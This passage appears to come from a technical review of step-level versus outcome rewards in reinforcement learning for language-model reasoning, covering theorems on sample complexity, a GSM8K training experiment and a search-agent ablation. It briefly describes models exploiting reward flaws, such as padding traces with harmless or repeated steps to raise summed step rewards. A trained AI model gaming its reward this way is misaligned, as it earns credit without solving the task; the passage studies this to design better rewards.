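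$Q$-values don't cancel. Monte Carlo soft labels are estimates of $Q$-values, and Jia and colleagues list *Math-Shepherd* among the methods that use them. For Tim's wrong trace, the invented soft labels were 0.875, 0.875, 0.375, 0.125 and 0. Suppose that $V_0$ is 0.75 and that a correct five-step solution has values of 0.875, 0.875, 1, 1 and 1.

| Trace | Sum of $Q$-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|
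| Tim's wrong trace | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| The same trace with three harmless remarks after step 2 | 4.875 | −0.75 |
| Correct five-step solution | 4.75 | +0.25 |

If training adds up the $Q$-values, the padded wrong trace scores higher than the correct solution. With advantages, each harmless remark earns zero.

The counterexample in Jia and colleagues' proof works without padding. A model first chooses between routes B and C, then finishes well or badly. Route B gives a reward of 1 if finished well and 0 if finished badly. Route C gives 2/3 if finished well and 1/2 if finished badly. The rater always chooses B at the start and would finish badly on either route.

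| Route, finished well | True reward | Sum of $Q$-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A model trained on these $Q$-values learns to take route C and loses a third of the available reward. Jia and colleagues call the common use of $Q$-values as step rewards "theoretically incorrect". Their example shows that the practice can fail, but not how often. The problem arises only when training adds up values from different steps. A search that compares candidates for the same next step ranks them the same way under both measures, because they all share the same $V(s)$.

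Using a rater's advantages as step rewards preserves the goal, even if the rater is weak, but doesn't necessarily speed up learning. If the rater can't solve the problem from any unfinished solution, every value before the final answer is zero, and the step rewards reduce to an outcome reward. A rater that can repair every mistake is equally unhelpful, because a wrong step doesn't lower its chance of success until the answer is final. Step rewards are therefore useful only if the rater's chance of success depends on what the model has written so far.

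Real step rewards are also only estimates. Suppose a learned reward differs from the true advantage by a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$. Jia and colleagues' proof limits the lost reward to

$$2H\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon_{\text{alg}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ is how far training falls short of the best score under the learned reward. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio between how often any policy (a rule for choosing the next step) takes a step and how often the data contain it. (The theorem as printed puts the mean squared error in place of $\varepsilon$, but the proof gives the root-mean-square error.)

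With $C=4$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and perfect training, the limit is 0.4 at ten steps and 4 at a hundred. The total reward never exceeds 1, so a limit of 4 guarantees nothing. Even with the right kind of step reward, small errors can still add up over a long trace.

### How much more data do outcome rewards need?

Jia and colleagues' main result concerns a fixed set of traces that someone has already collected. Each trace has $H$ steps and a total reward $R$, which is the sum of step rewards that the dataset doesn't record. The method looks for a step-reward function $\hat r$ whose sums match the recorded totals:

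$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{\text{traces}}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H}r(s_h,a_h)-R\right)^2.$$

It then fills in the missing step rewards with $\hat r$ and hands the data to any algorithm that normally learns from step rewards. Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\bigl|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\bigr|\ \lesssim\ H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

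On the left, $J(\pi)$ is the total reward the policy would really earn on average, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is what the fitted rewards predict. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. The terms on the right have the following effects:

- $n$ is the number of traces. Halving the error takes four times as many.
- $H$ is the length of a trace. Making traces twice as long multiplies the error by about 2.8.
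- $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of reward functions the method considers, which must include the true one. Because only its logarithm matters, the list can be very long.
- $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and it also enters only through a logarithm.
- $C(\pi)$ is the coverage coefficient for this policy. If the policy takes some step half the time but only 5% of the recorded traces contain it, the coefficient is at least 10.

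To reach an error of $\epsilon$, the method needs on the order of $H^3C\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ traces. In the worst case, even a method that sees the step rewards needs about $C/\epsilon^2$. Both numbers depend on the coverage $C$ and the error $\epsilon$ in the same way, and outcome supervision increases the number of traces by a factor that grows only as a power of the trace length $H$. Jia and colleagues therefore say that outcome supervision is no harder than step supervision, up to polynomial factors.

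Those factors can still be large. When Jia and colleagues adapt ARMOR, an existing algorithm that learns from step rewards, to use only outcomes, its guarantee requires $H^3$ times as many traces. For 100 steps, that is a million times as many. They leave open whether such a large gap is unavoidable.

### Why totals can reveal step rewards

Totals are enough, which may seem surprising because a fitted reward could match every total while being 0.3 too high early in each trace and 0.3 too low later. A new policy might then combine steps differently, so that the errors no longer cancel.

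The proof rules out large errors of this kind when different traces pass through the same state. Suppose two openings, $p_1$ and $p_2$, lead to the same state, and two endings, $q_1$ and $q_2$, can follow it. The data contain $p_1q_1$, $p_2q_1$ and $p_1q_2$, and the fitted totals are right for all three. If $e$ is the error in a part's fitted reward, then

$$e(p_1)=-e(q_1)=e(p_2),\qquad e(q_2)=-e(p_1).$$

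The errors for $p_2$ and $q_2$ therefore cancel too, so the fitted total is correct for $p_2q_2$, a trace that is not in the data. In general, the data have to cover the individual steps well, but not every complete trace.

Suppose a 20-step task has two options at each step, and both lead to the same next state. Random choices produce each option about half the time, so the coverage coefficient is 2. But covering every complete trace would mean covering $2^{20}$, or about a million, traces.

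Written reasoning doesn't usually have this structure. For a language model, the state is normally all the text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss DPO, a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Covering every step then means covering every trace, and in the 20-step example the coefficient rises from 2 to about a million. Outcome supervision is still no harder than step supervision in the theorem's sense, but the guarantees for both become too weak to be useful. The result is better suited to tasks with a compact state, such as the Towers of Hanoi, where the position of the disks contains all the information the model needs.

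The theorem also uses "step reward" more narrowly than most work on step-wise verifiers, to mean a part of the total reward. If a solution earns one point for a right final answer and nothing else, every earlier step has a reward of zero, so the outcome and step datasets contain the same information. A human label that marks step 3 as wrong adds information that the theorem doesn't cover. Jia and colleagues suggest that any observed advantage of process supervision probably comes from weaknesses in today's algorithms, but their result can't show this for labels like those in PRM800K.

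### When the model has to explore

The theorem also assumes that the data already contain the steps a good policy would take. In most reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model produces its own training traces, so it has to find those steps first.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies this situation and reports a fundamental separation between outcome feedback and step feedback. It describes a problem that is hard with outcome feedback alone, but that existing algorithms can solve in about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ rounds when given a reward for every step. Here $d$ is the dimension of the problem and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. The paper also gives an algorithm that learns from outcomes alone, and conditions under which the two kinds of feedback are statistically equivalent.

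This doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, who assume the model doesn't need to explore. A combination lock shows why exploration matters, though the example isn't from the paper. Suppose a lock has 20 switches and opens only when all are in the right position. Someone who learns only whether it opened may need $2^{20}$ attempts, but someone who also learns which switch is the first wrong one can fix that switch after each attempt and needs at most 21.

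Language models can face a similar problem on long solutions. If a model gets each of 100 steps right 95% of the time and never repairs a mistake, only 0.6% of its traces succeed. All the traces in a group of eight then fail about 95% of the time. When they do, every outcome reward is zero and equals the group's average, so the model learns nothing from the group. Step rewards would still distinguish a trace that went wrong at step 90 from one that went wrong at step 3.

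There are other remedies besides step rewards. Sampling about 500 traces would produce at least one success 95% of the time, and easier practice problems would raise the success rate. But both become less practical as traces get longer.

### A proposed rule for buying step labels

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, tries to calculate how much data step labels save. The theorem is about training a verifier on labelled reasoning traces. It claims that the number of examples needed with outcome labels, divided by the number needed with step labels, grows as

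$$\frac{T_{\text{out}}}{T_{\text{step}}}=\Theta\!\left(\frac{n}{\ln n}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of steps and $\Theta$ means "up to constant factors". For 20 steps, this predicts that step labels reduce the number of examples by a factor of about 6.7, and for 100 steps by about 21.7. Guo correctly points out that such a gap is compatible with the result from Jia and colleagues, which allows polynomial differences.

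The error bounds in the theorem don't support this rate. With $T$ examples, they are

$$\text{error with step labels}\le\frac{d\,n\ln(T/n)}{T},\qquad \text{error with outcome labels}\ge\frac{d\,n\ln T}{T},$$

where $d$ measures how complex the class of models is. The only difference is the logarithm. With 20 steps and 10,000 examples, the second expression is about 1.5 times the first, which is far from 6.7. The proof sketch gets the larger factor from a separate argument about searching for one faulty step hidden among $n$.

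Guo also tested the prediction on MATH, where the solutions averaged 14.3 steps. Outcome labels required 4.8 times as many examples as step labels to reach the same verifier error. The formula predicts 5.4, or 4.1 after an adjustment for noisy labels. This supports the idea that step labels save examples, but one average length can't establish how the saving grows with the number of steps $n$, because a rule of $n/3$ would also predict 4.8.

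The thesis uses the theorem to advise developers to choose step labels if different models can produce the same distribution of final answers through different intermediate steps. Guo says that almost all practical classes of models meet this condition, so the rule would nearly always favour step labels. The rule is also based on the number of examples rather than the number of labels. With 20 steps, a developer would need 6.7 times fewer examples but 20 labels for each, or about three times as many labels in total. Labelling each solution only up to its first error would reduce that total, while an answer key can provide outcome labels with almost no labelling work.

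According to Guo, the saving "transfers directly" to reinforcement learning because a reward for each step carries the same signal as a step label. The thesis contains no separate proof of this. Unlike a verifier, which learns from examples that someone else has chosen and labelled, a model in reinforcement learning generates its own traces and can exploit errors in the reward.

### Rewarding steps in a small model

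Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared the two kinds of reward directly. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's output.) They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 7,473 GSM8K problems and changed only the reward. The training method, GRPO, compares the rewards of several solutions to the same problem, in this case five.

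The outcome reward was 1 for the right final number and 0 otherwise. The step reward was the share of steps that matched a calculation in GSM8K's reference solution, with a penalty if the model used more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. Three versions mixed the two rewards.

| Weight on steps | Weight on outcome | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
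| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

Step rewards alone beat outcome rewards alone by 10 percentage points, or about 132 of the 1,319 test questions. The untrained model scored 33.1%, but it had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so its score isn't a fair baseline for the gains.

Adding a small step reward to the outcome reward seemed to hurt performance. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted, but they trained each version only once, so ordinary variation between runs could also explain the drop. The step reward may also have had more influence than its nominal 10% weight implies. GRPO normally rescales rewards within each group, so when all five answers are wrong, only the step reward distinguishes them, and it has its full effect.

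The quality of the reasoning followed a different pattern. Palandye and colleagues examined 45 test questions, evenly divided between easy, medium and hard:

| Reward | Logically well-formed traces | Difference in length from reference, in steps | Steps that match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 56% | 3.0 | 79% |
| Steps only | 22% | 6.5 | 64% |
| Outcome only | 40% | 3.6 | 77% |
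| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 60% | 3.5 | 84% |

According to the abstract, the step-only model wrote more valid steps and came closer to the reference length than the outcome-only model. These figures show the opposite. The step-only model was the worst on all three measures, including the share of matching steps, which it was rewarded for. The paper also describes the step-only model's traces as wordy, with some repeated steps. This looks like the effect of padding, although the length penalty should have discouraged it.

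The 90/10 mixture had the best reasoning scores and lost less than three points of accuracy, so a small outcome reward may help keep a step-rewarded model coherent. This is worth testing further, but the evidence is limited to 45 questions and one training run per reward, and the difference between 22% and 40% well-formed traces is only eight questions.

The accuracy result is more substantial, but it doesn't isolate the effect of more frequent rewards. The step reward used GSM8K's full human-written solutions, while the outcome reward used only their final numbers, so the step-rewarded model learned from more information. Rewards based on reference solutions are harder to exploit than those from a learned verifier, but they can penalise a valid solution that takes a different route. This matters more on harder problems, which often have several good approaches.

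Results with learned verifiers are more mixed. In Zhang, Shan and colleagues' experiments, rewards from the ordinary step-wise verifier worked worse than rewards from the answer key, while rewards from their own verifier worked slightly better than the answer key. The frequency of the step rewards mattered less than what they measured and how easily the model could exploit them.

### Removing step rewards from a search system

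Jiang and colleagues tested their step rewards by removing them one at a time. Their system, built on Qwen2.5-3B, answered questions from seven benchmarks by searching Wikipedia. They scored it by average F1, which here measures how closely an answer matches the reference answer.

| Training rewards | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Outcome, format, search quality and memory use | 33.6 |
| Without search quality | 25.5 |
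| Without memory use | 24.4 |
| Without either | 19.9 |

The last version wasn't trained on outcomes alone, because it still earned points for every correctly formatted action. The fall of almost 14 points is therefore weaker support for step rewards than it looks. Search-R1, a rival system that Jiang and colleagues list among those rewarded only for final answers, averaged 30.2 with the same base model, higher than any of the reduced versions.

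A plausible explanation is that without the judge's scores, format points made up most of the remaining step reward, so training rewarded a well-formed search whether or not it found anything useful. If so, the experiment shows that a badly chosen step reward can be worse than none. To find out how much the full set of step rewards helps, Jiang and colleagues would also have to train their own system on the outcome reward alone, because Search-R1 differs from their system in other ways, including the actions it can take.
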